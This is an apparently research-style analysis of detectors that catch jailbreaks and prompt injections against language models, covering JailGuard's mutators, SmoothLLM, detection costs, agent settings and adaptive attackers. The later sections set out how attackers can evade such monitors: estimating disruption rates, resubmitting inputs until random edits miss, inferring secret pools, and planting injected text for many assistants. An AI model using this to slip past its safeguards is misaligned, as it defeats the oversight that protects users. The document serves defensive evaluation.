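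Zhang and colleagues also kept only attacks that worked on the unaltered target model because, in their view, a prompt that fails to attack the system matters little to its security. That is a reasonable definition for a detector that protects one model, but it removes many of the attacks whose q is close to 1. A collection built for other models will include such attacks. Anyone repeating the comparison could run each original prompt first and report recall separately for the attacks that work.

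Benign inputs can also lower AUROC. The contrastive-scoring test included 450 questions from VizWiz about everyday photographs. JailGuard's image pool rotates about a third of its variants, and rotating a picture can change the correct answer or make writing harder to read. On Qwen, this caused many false alarms. JailGuard gave high scores to benign pictures and low scores to attacks that Qwen refused every time, which together could push AUROC below 0.5.

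### Catching an attack and blocking an answer

Detectors and defences such as SmoothLLM are measured differently, so their results need to be read separately. Recall is the share of attacks that a detector flags. Attack success is the share of attacks that still get a harmful answer with the defence running, and it depends on the target model's own refusals as well as on the defence.

Those refusals can account for much of a result. Nian and colleagues gave their benchmark attacks to four models without a defence. CogVLM refused 14% of the MM-SafetyBench prompts and 40% of those from JailBreakV-28K, while GPT-4o mini refused 48% and 83%. A defence that did nothing would therefore look much better on GPT-4o mini than on CogVLM.

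Flagging an attack doesn't necessarily stop the model from answering it. Nian and colleagues built a defence from JailDAM that adds a warning before each flagged prompt and then lets the model respond. On JailBreakV-28K, GPT-4o mini refused every attack under this defence, while CogVLM refused only 75%. The outcome depended on how the model responded to the warning. Blocking all flagged prompts would avoid this problem, but it would also block harmless prompts that were flagged by mistake.

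SmoothLLM and SemanticSmooth return an answer chosen by majority vote, so researchers usually judge them by attack success. In an August 2026 audit of input-side defences on six open-weight models, attack success averaged 16.00% under semantic smoothing, 2.67 percentage points higher than with no defence. Only about 13% of the attacks worked on the undefended models, so the defence had few to stop, and the attackers did not adapt their prompts to it. The small increase could be chance, but rewriting could also make a prompt more effective by removing the wording that led the model to refuse.

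Encoded attacks, which hide the request in a code the model can work out, have produced a clearer failure. In a July 2026 study on vision-language models, attack success stayed above 80% (81% and 83%) when the number of SemanticSmooth's variants rose from five to ten. If a jailbreak survives most rewrites, voting over more of them makes the wrong verdict more likely.

JailGuard's recall can't be calculated from that result, because JailGuard might raise an alarm over a single refusal that doesn't change the vote's outcome. If all ten variants got harmful answers, both methods would fail.

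### When another mutator helps

A broad pool helps against an attack its designer didn't foresee only if at least one of its mutators disrupts that attack. Suppose a detector makes two punctuation variants, four targeted-insertion variants and two translations, and raises an alarm if the attack is disrupted in any of them. If a new attack survives the punctuation and insertion edits but each translation independently disrupts it 40% of the time, the detector catches it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). A detector that used only targeted insertion would miss it.

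If no mutator in the pool disrupts the attack, however, adding variants or changing the probabilities doesn't help. The detector may still flag the attack because the model's answers vary on their own, but answers to benign prompts vary too, so recall falls to roughly the false-positive rate. Recall can be even lower if the attack makes the model answer in a fixed format, since such answers may vary less than answers to ordinary requests.

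The number of mutators in a pool is a poor measure of its coverage. Suppose that each of three mutators has a 50% chance of being useful against a new attack type. If they succeed or fail independently, at least one will be useful 87.5% of the time. If two of them always succeed or fail together, the figure drops to 75%. JailGuard's text pool may be closer to the second case, because punctuation insertion and targeted insertion both add characters and leave the original wording in place. Adding several more character edits to a pool could therefore barely increase its coverage.

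Using more varied mutators can't easily solve the problem of semantic attacks. Designers want mutators that preserve a prompt's meaning, because otherwise the answers to benign prompts change too. An attack that works entirely through its meaning will survive such a mutator just as a benign prompt does, so the assumption that attacks are more fragile than ordinary requests fails.

One example from FigTxt asks how to analyze a person's facial features to predict their personality traits. The contrastive-scoring paper shows three differently worded versions of the request, two of which leave out personality. The model complied with all three, and its answers were similar, so the divergence was low. The model answered requests on this topic even without an odd suffix or role-play story.

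Fluent wording alone doesn't make an attack this robust, since synonym replacement caught nearly all of the TAP prompts, which are also ordinary English. A fluent attack can depend on a particular phrase, or on a fictional setting that a summary would remove. A designer would need to know what an attack depends on to choose a useful new mutator, and could only guess at this for an unseen attack type.

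## How many variants to run and what they cost

Running more variants helps against an attack that the mutators disrupt only occasionally, because each variant gives the attack another chance to fail. Each variant also requires another query and makes it more likely that a harmless prompt will get an odd answer. Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard with two to 32 variants and chose eight.

### What happens as N grows

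The test used a random sample of 1,000 text inputs and 200 image inputs, because making 32 variants of everything in the collection would have taken billions of paid tokens, the word fragments providers charge for. With JailGuard's mixture, recall rose from 66.25% at two variants to 100% at 32 on text, and from 60% to 100% on images. If the image sample kept the collection's proportions, it had only 80 attacks, so the image figures could easily be a few points off.

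For most mutators, however, accuracy peaked between six and 14 variants and then fell. Synonym replacement and translation, which raise the most false alarms, sometimes ended up with accuracy below 76.90%, SmoothLLM's best result in the same experiment.

For example, one harmless prompt asks whether Antarctica is at the North or the South Pole, and over 70% of its variants got the same plain sentence about the southern pole. With enough variants, the model occasionally gave a longer answer that explained both polar regions and reached the same conclusion, which raised the divergence to 0.11, more than five times the threshold.

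A simple calculation gives a similar peak. Suppose one disrupted variant is enough to raise an alarm, the disruption rate q is 0.30 for attacks and 0.02 for benign inputs, and 40% of inputs are attacks, as in Zhang and colleagues' collection.

| Variants, N | Attacks caught | Benign inputs flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 4% | 78% |
| 4 | 76% | 8% | 86% |
| 8 | 94% | 15% | 89% |
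| 16 | 99.7% | 28% | 83% |
| 32 | over 99.9% | 48% | 71% |

Accuracy is highest at seven variants. After that, hardly any missed attacks remain to be caught, while false alarms keep rising.

The number of variants that gives the highest accuracy depends on how common attacks are. With one attack per 1,000 inputs, every extra variant in this example would lower accuracy, because it would add far more false alarms than caught attacks. The range of six to 14 variants applies to a test collection in which two in five inputs are attacks, so an operator with ordinary traffic would need to check it before using it.

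The peak also comes from the alarm rule. JailGuard raises an alarm if any pair of answers diverges enough, and the number of pairs grows from 28 with eight answers to 496 with 32. Zhang and colleagues seem to have kept the same threshold throughout. If the detector in the example ran 32 variants but needed four disrupted ones for an alarm, it would catch 99.5% of attacks and flag only 0.4% of benign inputs. Real inputs fit the example less well, since open-ended requests have a much higher q than 0.02. Still, a designer who runs more variants should also make the alarm harder to trigger, to benefit from the extra evidence.

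The 100% recall at 32 variants is less impressive than it sounds. A detector that flags nearly half of all harmless prompts will also flag many attacks that its mutators never disrupted, because the model worded one answer unusually. At N = 32, the detector may well flag Zhang and colleagues' example of a TAP prompt about carrying valuables across a border even if no variant disrupted the attack.

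Recall also rises more slowly with added variants than it would if every attack were equally fragile. If all attacks had a q of 0.42, two variants would catch 66% of them, close to the measured figure, and eight would catch 98.7%, but JailGuard's recall with eight variants was 86.1% on the full collection. Some attacks therefore probably fail after almost any edit, so two variants are enough to catch them. Others survive most edits, and nearly all the benefit of running more than two variants comes from catching these. An operator can't know in advance which group a new attack belongs to.

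For tight budgets, Zhang and colleagues recommend four to six variants, which they say lowers accuracy and recall slightly. Even with two variants, every JailGuard mutator had higher recall than SmoothLLM's best result at any budget, which was 55.25%.

### Tokens, seconds and memory

Answering each variant took one to two seconds and about 450 tokens. Eight variants used 3,600 to 4,000 tokens, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that running them in one batch would also take one to two seconds. Batching needs more memory, though. On MiniGPT-4, each image and its instruction added 0.49 GB to the model's 15.68 GB, and eight added 3.95 GB, an increase of 25.20%.

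These figures leave out the original prompt. If the detector raises no alarm, the system still has to answer that prompt, so the total is nine queries instead of one. The operator can run the original alongside the variants and hold back its answer until the verdict is ready. This hides most of the delay, but the user can no longer watch the answer appear word by word.

Zhang and colleagues put the cost of checking one prompt at about $0.01 at GPT-3.5 prices, which works out at roughly $2.50 per million tokens. Prices change often and differ widely between models, so the token count will stay useful for longer. Each check uses about 4,000 tokens, which cost 0.004 × p dollars at a price of p dollars per million. At $10 per million, a check costs four cents, and a service with 100,000 inputs a day would pay $4,000 a day.

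Newer models can also use many more tokens per answer. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each reply, eight variants of even a one-line question take at least 40,000 tokens, ten times what Zhang and colleagues measured.

A designer could save money by stopping each answer after, say, 50 tokens, since refusals usually show in the first sentence. This would work badly against attacks that dictate the opening words of the answer, because the informative part comes after those words.

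Another way is to have a smaller model answer the variants. Zhang and colleagues suggest this for future work but see two problems. A weak model may give meaningless answers to complicated prompts, which would cause false alarms, and a model with little safety training may not refuse anything. A third problem is that an attack that works on the target model may fail on the smaller one, in which case the smaller model's answers would be little help in predicting what the target model would do. For now, Zhang and colleagues recommend using the target model itself.

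### Long contexts and agents

Chat prompts are typically short, but an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account) may read tens of thousands of tokens before each step. These include its instructions, tool descriptions, the task history and any documents it has opened.

Suppose an agent reads 50,000 tokens and writes 500 at each of 20 steps. At $2.50 per million tokens, the task costs about $2.50. Checking every step with eight variants of the whole context adds 160 queries and about $20.

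Providers can reduce the cost of repeated text by prefix caching, which stores the model's internal calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins in exactly the same way. In a standard language model, the calculations for each token depend on all the tokens before it, so changing one character near the start makes the stored calculations useless for everything after it.

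JailGuard's insertion mutators edit each character with a probability of at least 0.005, so the first edit comes, on average, no more than about 200 characters in. At four characters per token, that is about 50 tokens into a 50,000-token input. Translation changes the text from the first sentence, so there is no unchanged prefix whose computation can be reused.

Caching saves much more if the detector alters only untrusted text and the system puts that text last. Suppose the agent has just opened a 2,000-token web page, and the 48,000 tokens before it are the same in every variant. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, each variant costs 86% less than it would without caching.

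This also leaves the agent's own instructions unedited. At JailGuard's base rate, a 50,000-token context would receive about 1,000 edits, enough to break file names, commands and web addresses in a harmless task. But the saving depends on knowing where the attack is. If the agent read the planted text ten steps earlier, that text is now in the history, which the detector does not edit.

Variants must also not trigger real actions. Zhang and colleagues describe recruitment software that automatically emails applicants after a model assesses their CVs. If all eight variants ran through the full system, an applicant could get eight emails. An attack would do more damage, because the model may still follow the attacker's instruction in most variants. At q = 0.30, it would do so in between five and six of the eight, on average, before the detector had produced a result.

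The detector therefore has to stop each variant when the model issues a tool call, and compare the calls instead of their results. Even a tool that only reads can do harm, since an agent can leak a password by putting it into the address of a web page it requests. JailGuard's averaged word vectors would be poorly suited to comparing these calls, because two emails that differ only in the recipient's address would look almost identical, although that difference may be the whole attack. An exact comparison of the tool, the recipient and the amount would take less compute and be more reliable.

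Some attacks take effect only after a tool returns its result. To test those, the designer would have to give every variant the same recorded or simulated result, but a simulation can't cover every action an agent might try.

Delay matters more when an agent controls a machine. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested six safeguards on household robots in a simulator. They measured delay as the average time a robot spent on a task with the safeguard, divided by the time without it. Fixed rules added almost no delay, small trained classifiers added a modest amount, and safeguards that consulted a language model added the most. Their list of 15 safeguards includes neither JailGuard nor SmoothLLM, so the benchmark doesn't show how much mutators would slow a robot down. If each check took one to two seconds, checking 20 movements would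 add 20 to 40 seconds to the task.

### What false alarms cost

On ordinary traffic, false alarms can easily cost more than the queries. JailGuard's text mixture has a recall of 86.10% and a false-positive rate of 13.83%. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, the share of alarms that are real is

(0.001 × 0.8610) / (0.001 × 0.8610 + 0.999 × 0.1383) = 0.0062,

or about one alarm in 160.

A service with 100,000 inputs a day would get 86 true alarms and about 13,800 false ones. Reviewing each alarm for one minute would take 29 people working eight hours a day. At $30 an hour, they would cost about $7,000 a day, compared with $1,000 for running the variants at Zhang and colleagues' price of one cent per check.

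Automatically blocking every flagged prompt avoids the wages, but the service then turns away about one harmless request in seven. A milder response does less harm when a flag is wrong. For example, the system could answer a flagged prompt with its tools switched off, or ask the user to confirm an action before carrying it out.

The false-positive rate would have to be 160 times lower, about 0.086%, for half of all alarms to be real at this attack rate with recall unchanged. The share of real alarms can also be smaller on different data. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* reports rates for JailGuard on LLaVA at which only one alarm in about 410 would be real.

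### Stopping early

A detector that always runs eight variants uses as much computation on an obvious case as on a doubtful one. Wang and colleagues avoid this in their image detector with the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald described in 1947. After each variant, the test measures how much better the answers so far fit an attack than a normal input, and the detector stops running variants once the evidence is strong enough either way.

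With a language model, the detector would first answer the original prompt, then compare each variant's answer with its answer to the original.

1. Choose a disruption rate p₀ for benign inputs and a higher rate p₁ for attacks, and set the acceptable rates of false alarms (α) and missed attacks (β). In this example, p₀ is 0.02, p₁ is 0.30, and both error rates are 5%.
2. Run one variant and record whether its answer is materially different from the original's.
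3. After n variants, of which c got a different answer, calculate the ratio p₁^c × (1 − p₁)^(n − c) / [p₀^c × (1 − p₀)^(n − c)].
4. Raise an alarm if the ratio is at least (1 − β)/α, which is 19. Let the input pass if it is at most β/(1 − α), which is 0.053. Otherwise, run another variant.

Each changed answer multiplies the ratio by 0.30/0.02, or 15, and each unchanged answer multiplies it by 0.70/0.98, or about 0.71. One changed answer therefore never raises an alarm, but two within the first nine variants do. An input with no changed answers passes after nine variants, and one with exactly one changed answer passes after 18.

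Wald's approximation for the average length of the test gives about ten variants for benign inputs and five for attacks. It assumes that the ratio stops exactly at one of the two limits, but here two changed answers can take it to 225, far past the limit of 19. Calculating the average over all possible sequences of answers gives 10.6 variants for benign inputs and 7.0 for attacks. The table compares the test with two detectors that run a fixed number of variants. Fourteen is the smallest fixed number that keeps both error rates below 5%.

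| Detector | Variants per benign input | Variants per attack | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 variants, one changed answer needed | 8 | 8 | 14.9% | 5.8% |
| 14 variants, two changed answers needed | 14 | 14 | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| Sequential test | 10.6 | 7.0 | 1.5% | 4.8% |

The sequential test runs about a quarter fewer variants than the 14-variant detector on benign inputs, which make up most of the traffic, and half as many on attacks. It runs more variants on benign inputs than the eight-variant detector, but raises a tenth as many false alarms.

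The sequential test's weak point is the choice of p₁. An untested attack may have a q of 0.10. The sequential test would catch such an attack only 37% of the time, while running eight variants and flagging the input if any answer changes would catch it 57% of the time. Wang and colleagues avoid guessing p₁ by setting both rates relative to normal images. This is sensible for unseen attacks, but the test needs more variants the closer p₁ is to p₀.

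If a pool has several mutators but only translation disrupts an attack, the test could let the attack pass before running enough translated variants. The detector should alternate between mutators from the start, so that no mutator is left until the ninth or tenth variant.

Wang and colleagues report an average of 33 variants per image on handwritten digits and 46.5 on CIFAR-10's color pictures, but these counts are hard to reconcile with their formula. For the digits, they set p₀ at 0.17% and p₁ at no more than 0.51%. At those rates, a digit whose label never changed would need about 860 variants to pass, yet they report an average of 58 for normal digits at that setting. As they describe it, the test also checks its limits only after a label change, so such a digit could never pass. The code they ran presumably differed from the published procedure.

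Running dozens of variants takes little time with a small image classifier. *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2018) applies the sequential test to altered copies of the classifier instead of altered images. Making a usable copy took between 1.4 and 16.1 seconds, but a detector can prepare the copies in advance and reuse them for every image. Classifying an image took less than a thousandth of a second per copy, so a decision based on 69 copies could take under 0.05 seconds. The researchers also found that normal images generally needed more copies than attacks did, as in the language-model example above.

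A language model would need one to two minutes to give 69 answers in a row. Even the 10.6 variants in the example would take about 10 to 20 seconds, because each answer determines whether another variant is needed. Small batches are a reasonable compromise. If the detector runs three variants at a time and checks the ratio after each batch, 83% of benign inputs with q = 0.02 pass after three batches, which take three to six seconds.

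### A cheap first stage

Most traffic is harmless, so the largest saving comes from not running variants on most of it. A lightweight detector can screen every input first and forward only the suspicious ones to the mutators. If it forwards 5% of inputs and the mutators make eight variants of each, the system runs an average of 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 variants per input.

False alarms fall too, because both stages must flag an input to raise an alarm. If JailGuard flagged 13.83% of the benign inputs it received, the two stages together would flag 0.69% of all benign inputs. With one attack per 1,000 inputs and a first stage that forwards 90% of attacks, about one alarm in ten would be real, compared with one in 160 for JailGuard alone. The actual improvement would probably be smaller, because a first stage tends to forward harmless prompts that look dangerous, and the model answers some of those inconsistently,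 which causes JailGuard to raise more false alarms.

Using a first stage to filter inputs lowers recall, because an attack that it doesn't forward never reaches the mutators. The two stages together therefore can't catch a larger share of attacks than the first stage forwards. If the first stage forwards 90% of attacks and the mutators catch 86.1% of those, overall recall is 77.5%, assuming that the two stages fail independently.

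The loss could be far greater for an unseen attack type. If the first stage can't distinguish a new jailbreak from ordinary traffic, it forwards only about 5% of those attacks, so overall recall on them is at most about 5%, even though the mutators might have caught nearly all of them. An operator who adds mutators to catch unfamiliar attacks therefore loses much of the benefit by putting a filter trained on familiar attacks in front of them.

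Also sending a random 1% of the remaining inputs to the mutators would add fewer than 0.1 variants per input on average. This would stop very few attacks, but the operator could use the results to see what kind of attack the first stage was missing.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a different filter, which would pick out open-ended requests and harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so they don't cause false alarms. An attacker could try to get past this filter by making a jailbreak look like a request for name suggestions.

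Detectors that read the target model's hidden states are good candidates for the first stage because they need only one forward pass, in which the model processes the prompt without generating an answer. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* reports timings for its two detectors on LLaVA-1.6-7B, where the forward pass itself took 0.6383 seconds.

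| Detector | How it scores an input | Extra time | Share of forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| KCD | Distance to the nearest known examples | 0.0260 s | about 4% |
| MCD | Distance to groups of known examples | 0.0355 s | about 5.5% |

The model has to run the forward pass anyway before it can answer. Each detector needed less than 0.015 GB of extra memory and classifies the prompt before the model starts its answer, so the operator also avoids the computation of answering blocked prompts. Eight variants would need eight forward passes, or 5.1 seconds of processing on the same setup, before the model began any of the answers. Batching would shorten the wait, but most of the computation would remain.

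At its default threshold and in its best setting on LLaVA, KCD flagged 94.1% of malicious inputs and 10.1% of benign ones. As a first stage at that threshold, it would cut the average on mostly benign traffic to about 0.8 variants per input. But it would hardly ever pass on jailbreaks spread over several turns, which these detectors mostly missed until they had a few examples.

Reading hidden states also requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model through an ordinary interface doesn't have. The company could run a separate open model as its first stage, but the signals would come from a model that the attacker may not be targeting. In the contrastive-scoring work, the better of two classifiers trained on the output of FLAVA, a separate general-purpose model, had an AUROC of only 0.617. A filter that weak would have to forward a large share of traffic to avoid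 discarding attacks, which would eliminate most of the saving.

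## Attackers who know the mutators

Most of the tests described so far used attacks that were not designed with the detector in mind. An adaptive attacker knows how the detector works and looks for an input whose effect survives every mutator in the pool.

Testing a detector against an adaptive attacker differs from testing it on an unseen attack type, because an adaptive attacker knows the detector well but may use a method its designer has already seen. Aldahdooh and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker knows the target model but not the detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what type of detector it is and has to estimate how it behaves. A perfect-knowledge attacker also knows the detector's configuration. Holding out an attack type during tuning tests only the zero-knowledge case.

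High recall on a fixed collection of attacks is weak evidence that a detector will catch adaptive ones. If the detector catches 99 attacks out of 100, an adaptive attacker uses the one it misses.

### Do the mutators' demands conflict?

Combining mutators should make the attacker's job harder, because one input has to survive several kinds of edit. Suppose one candidate attack in ten survives any given mutator. If surviving one mutator doesn't change an attack's chance of surviving another, one candidate in 1,000 survives all three mutators in a pool of three. The attacker then has to test 1,000 candidates on average, instead of the ten needed against a single mutator.

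If the same tenth of candidates survives every mutator, however, the pool is no harder to pass than a single mutator. Even 1,000 candidates is a modest number for an automated search. The pool would stop the attacker completely only if surviving one mutator ruled out surviving another.

For text, surviving one mutator may not conflict with surviving another, since some semantic attacks survive every mutator without being designed to. A more likely conflict is between surviving the mutators and getting past the target model's safety training. A jailbreak often needs a disguise to get past that training, but the mutators break the disguise if it is fragile, and the model refuses the request without it. Prompt injections avoid this conflict when the attacker's task is harmless in itself, since a model has no safety reason to refuse to answer "Not spam".

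### Weak defences combined

He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested in *Adversarial Example Defenses* whether several weak defences for image classifiers add up to a strong one. They sampled 100 test images from MNIST and 100 from CIFAR-10, and kept those the classifier labelled correctly. Their attacker had full knowledge of the classifier and the defence.

They measured each attack image's distortion from the original by squaring the change in every pixel value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Turning one MNIST pixel from black to white gives a distortion of 1.

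One of the defences was feature squeezing, which compares the classifier's prediction on an image with its predictions on simplified copies. He et al. attacked two squeezers separately and then the detector that combines them, and succeeded on every image in all three cases. The table gives the average distortion, with an undefended classifier for comparison.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
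| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| 2×2 median filter | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Rounding (one bit for MNIST, three for CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Both, combined in a detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, attacking the combination required 23% more distortion than attacking rounding alone. The combination's distortion of 4.76 is equivalent to turning about 23 of the image's 784 pixels from black to white, compared with about 15 for rounding alone and two for no defense. On CIFAR-10, a distortion of 0.601 is equivalent to shifting each of the 3,072 color values by about 1% of its range, which a person would not notice.

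The CIFAR-10 combination took less distortion to defeat than rounding alone. But an image that passes the combined detector will usually have kept its false label after rounding too, so the combination should be at least as hard to defeat. The search against rounding alone probably missed smaller changes that would have worked. The figures are therefore the smallest distortions that He and colleagues found, and a better search might find smaller ones.

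On CIFAR-10, the attack images also had a lower average detector score (0.168) than the unaltered images (0.225). A stricter threshold would probably have flagged many unaltered images before it caught the attacks.

He and colleagues tested two other combinations. The first was a group of classifiers, most of them specialists in a subset of the labels, and it treated disagreement among them as a sign of an attack. On MNIST, fooling all the relevant classifiers at once took 81% more distortion than fooling a single classifier, but the attack again succeeded on every image. The second combined three independently developed detectors on CIFAR-10 and flagged an input if any of them did. The attack evaded all three, with average distortion rising from 0.11 without a detector to 0.18.

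They used the same three detectors to test whether an image built to pass one would also pass the others.

| Images built to pass | Passed detector A | Passed detector B | Passed detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Detector B | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Detector C | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Detector C adds little to A or B, because nearly every image that passed either one also passed C. A and B overlap less, so an attacker has to do extra work to pass both. But the joint attack passed all three with little distortion, so their requirements don't conflict.

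The designers of feature squeezing disputed the MNIST result. They reran the attack on a different classifier, with a threshold of 0.0029 instead of about 0.31. The attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label counted, and on 24% when it had to produce the least likely label. They also objected that the attack could change pixels without limit, which made some digits unrecognizable. When they capped the change to any pixel at 0.3, the success rate fell to 1% or less. But that cap favors the defence, because a black pixel that changes by 0.3 still rounds to black. They didn't repeat the attack on CIFAR-10, where the distortions were much smaller.

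### What this means for language models

The 100% success rate doesn't carry over to language models. The attacker in He et al. could adjust pixel values gradually, knowing exactly how the classifier would respond. Text changes in whole characters or words, and many attackers can't access the target model's internals. The squeezers were also fixed, whereas JailGuard edits at random and includes translation, which is much harder to analyze mathematically than a median filter.

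Attacking a language model is easier in another respect, because a jailbreak can be any text, while an adversarial image has to stay close to the original picture. The added distortion that was a drawback for attackers in the image tests therefore has no real equivalent for someone writing a jailbreak.

The study also shows that non-adaptive tests can be misleading. Feature squeezing's MNIST combination had caught every image from CW₂, an attack that minimizes the overall size of the change. He and colleagues adapted CW₂ to defeat a combination of the same two squeezers, although that combination used a looser threshold. Good results against many non-adaptive attacks, on images or text, therefore don't show that a combined detector will withstand an adaptive one.

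Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They adapted attacks to 12 recent language-model defences and bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time. Neither JailGuard nor SmoothLLM was among the 12.

### JailGuard's adaptive test

Zhang and colleagues ran one adaptive test. They took 200 text attacks from their collection and made a second version of each, designed to make the targeted mutators choose the wrong sentences to edit most heavily. They then ran two targeted and two random mutators, each on its own, with GPT-3.5 as the target model. All the inputs were attacks, so the accuracy they report is recall.

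| Mutator | Original attacks caught | Adapted attacks caught | Change, in prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted replacement | 90.00% | 84.00% | −12 |
| Targeted insertion | 84.00% | 82.50% | −3 |
| Random replacement | 82.00% | 80.00% | −4 |
| Random insertion | 80.00% | 78.50% | −3 |

The random mutators serve as a control, since the attack can't mislead a mutator that doesn't select sentences. They still caught three or four fewer adapted prompts, perhaps by chance or because the added text changed the prompts in other ways. Targeted insertion lost no more prompts than random insertion, so the test provides no evidence that the attack misled it. Targeted replacement lost eight more prompts than random replacement, but still caught more of the adapted attacks than any of the other three mutators.

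Zhang and colleagues attribute the small size of the losses to the random edits that the targeted mutators still make outside the sentences they select. This is plausible, since an attacker who misleads the selection step only makes a targeted mutator act much like a random one.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that JailGuard can resist adaptive attacks, but this goes well beyond what they tested. The attack targeted one step in two mutators, not the divergence score or the combined pool. It didn't involve translation, which produces about a quarter of the variants in JailGuard's text mixture. A full test would give the attacker access to the whole detector and count an attempt as successful only if the input raised no alarm and still worked on the target model. They don't mention checking whether the adapted prompts still worked. If some had stopped working, unanimous refusals could have counted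 as detections.

### Random edits

An attacker can't predict where JailGuard's next edit will fall, but the edits always come from the same distribution. Each attack therefore has a stable disruption rate, q, under a given mutator. An attacker who can observe many random draws can estimate q by averaging. At q = 0.30, an estimate from 100 draws has a standard error of about five percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish attacks that the mutator disrupts often from those it rarely disrupts.

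Randomness therefore makes the attacker's search take more time and computation, but an attack can still withstand the mutations on average. If an attacker lowered q from 0.30 to 0.02, the chance that at least one of eight variants is disrupted would fall from 94% to 15%. A benign input with the same q would raise an alarm just as often, so the detector couldn't distinguish it from the attack.

The designers of feature squeezing tried adding randomness on MNIST by varying the cutoff at which a pixel rounds to black or white. With no limit on pixel changes, this reduced the earlier attack's success rate from 68% to 17% when any wrong label counted as success. When they adapted the attack to several cutoffs at once, the rate rose to 46.5%, but the images became more distorted and many were unrecognizable. If the attack had to produce the least likely label, the adapted version succeeded 28.5%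 of the time, slightly more often than the earlier attack had without randomness.

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined three random defences for image classifiers. They made a fixed version of each by reusing the same random noise for every image, then attacked both versions. One defence was randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input and is the method behind SmoothLLM. With about five copies or more, the fixed version resisted attacks as well as the random one. A second defence also performed almost identically whether fixed or random.

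The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then uses an image-generating model to remove both the noise and the attacker's changes. It classified 88% of attacked images correctly with fresh random noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern, but alternating between three fixed patterns worked as well as fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection in these defences comes from the voting or cleaning. By analogy, a mutator pool probably gets more of its strength from the variety of its edits than from their unpredictability.

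There is evidence that randomness helps against attackers who can only submit inputs and see the results. Many people who attack commercial language models are in that position, so random edits may still be useful.

### Secret and changing pools

An operator could keep the choice of mutators secret. JailGuard's code and default settings are public, so the operator would have to choose a pool other than the default. The eight text mutators allow only 56 pools of three, and an attack that survives all eight mutators survives every pool. The operator could also write new mutators, but a new character edit may disrupt much the same attacks as the existing ones.

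A limited-knowledge attacker can also estimate a secret mutator pool by observing which inputs the detector blocks and which it accepts. Secrecy still helps against people who try a few published attacks and give up, but an operator cannot reliably measure how long the pool will stay secret.

Changing the pool regularly would make some of that knowledge out of date. The benefit depends on how often an attack built for one pool also passes the next. If pools behaved like the three image detectors that He and colleagues compared, a change would stop from 4% to 82% of the attacks built for the previous pool. Switching between two sets of character edits would probably stop a share near the low end of that range. Each new pool would also need its own threshold.

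### Limits on repeated attempts

Random edits have a further weakness, because an attacker can resubmit the same input and get new random edits. Lucas and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor". If a defence handles an attack correctly with probability p on each independent attempt, it handles all k attempts correctly with probability p^k. In their test on CIFAR-10, randomized smoothing became less reliable as the number of attempts grew, while the fixed version gave the same answer every time.

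For an attack with q = 0.30, all eight variants fail to disrupt it 5.8% of the time. If one disrupted variant is enough to raise an alarm, the attack has a 16% chance of getting through at least once in 3 attempts, 51% in 12 attempts and 95% in 50 attempts.

Fixed edits would prevent this, but an input that passed once would probably keep passing, and the attacker could share it. A compromise would be to generate the edits from the input and a secret key, so that the same text always gets the same edits but outsiders can't predict them. An attacker could still get new edits by slightly rewording the attack.

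Limiting attempts is therefore a natural addition to random edits, but false alarms make strict limits impractical. JailGuard's text mixture flags 13.8% of benign prompts. If those alarms were independent, a rule that suspended users after three alarms would suspend 53% of harmless users within their first 20 prompts. Suspending only users with alarms on eight of their last ten prompts would affect almost no harmless users, but the attacker in the example would have a 45% chance of success within ten attempts.

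Limits on user accounts also do little against prompt injection. An attacker can plant one text where many people's assistants will read it, so that each reading is a separate attempt from a different, innocent user's account. If the text gets through 5.8% of the time and 1,000 assistants read it, about 58 would follow the planted instruction.

An operator can't limit attack attempts made outside its service. If the target model is openly released, an attacker can run a copy privately with JailGuard's public code. Limits are more useful when the model is available only through the operator's service, although the attacker may still be able to practise on a similar model.
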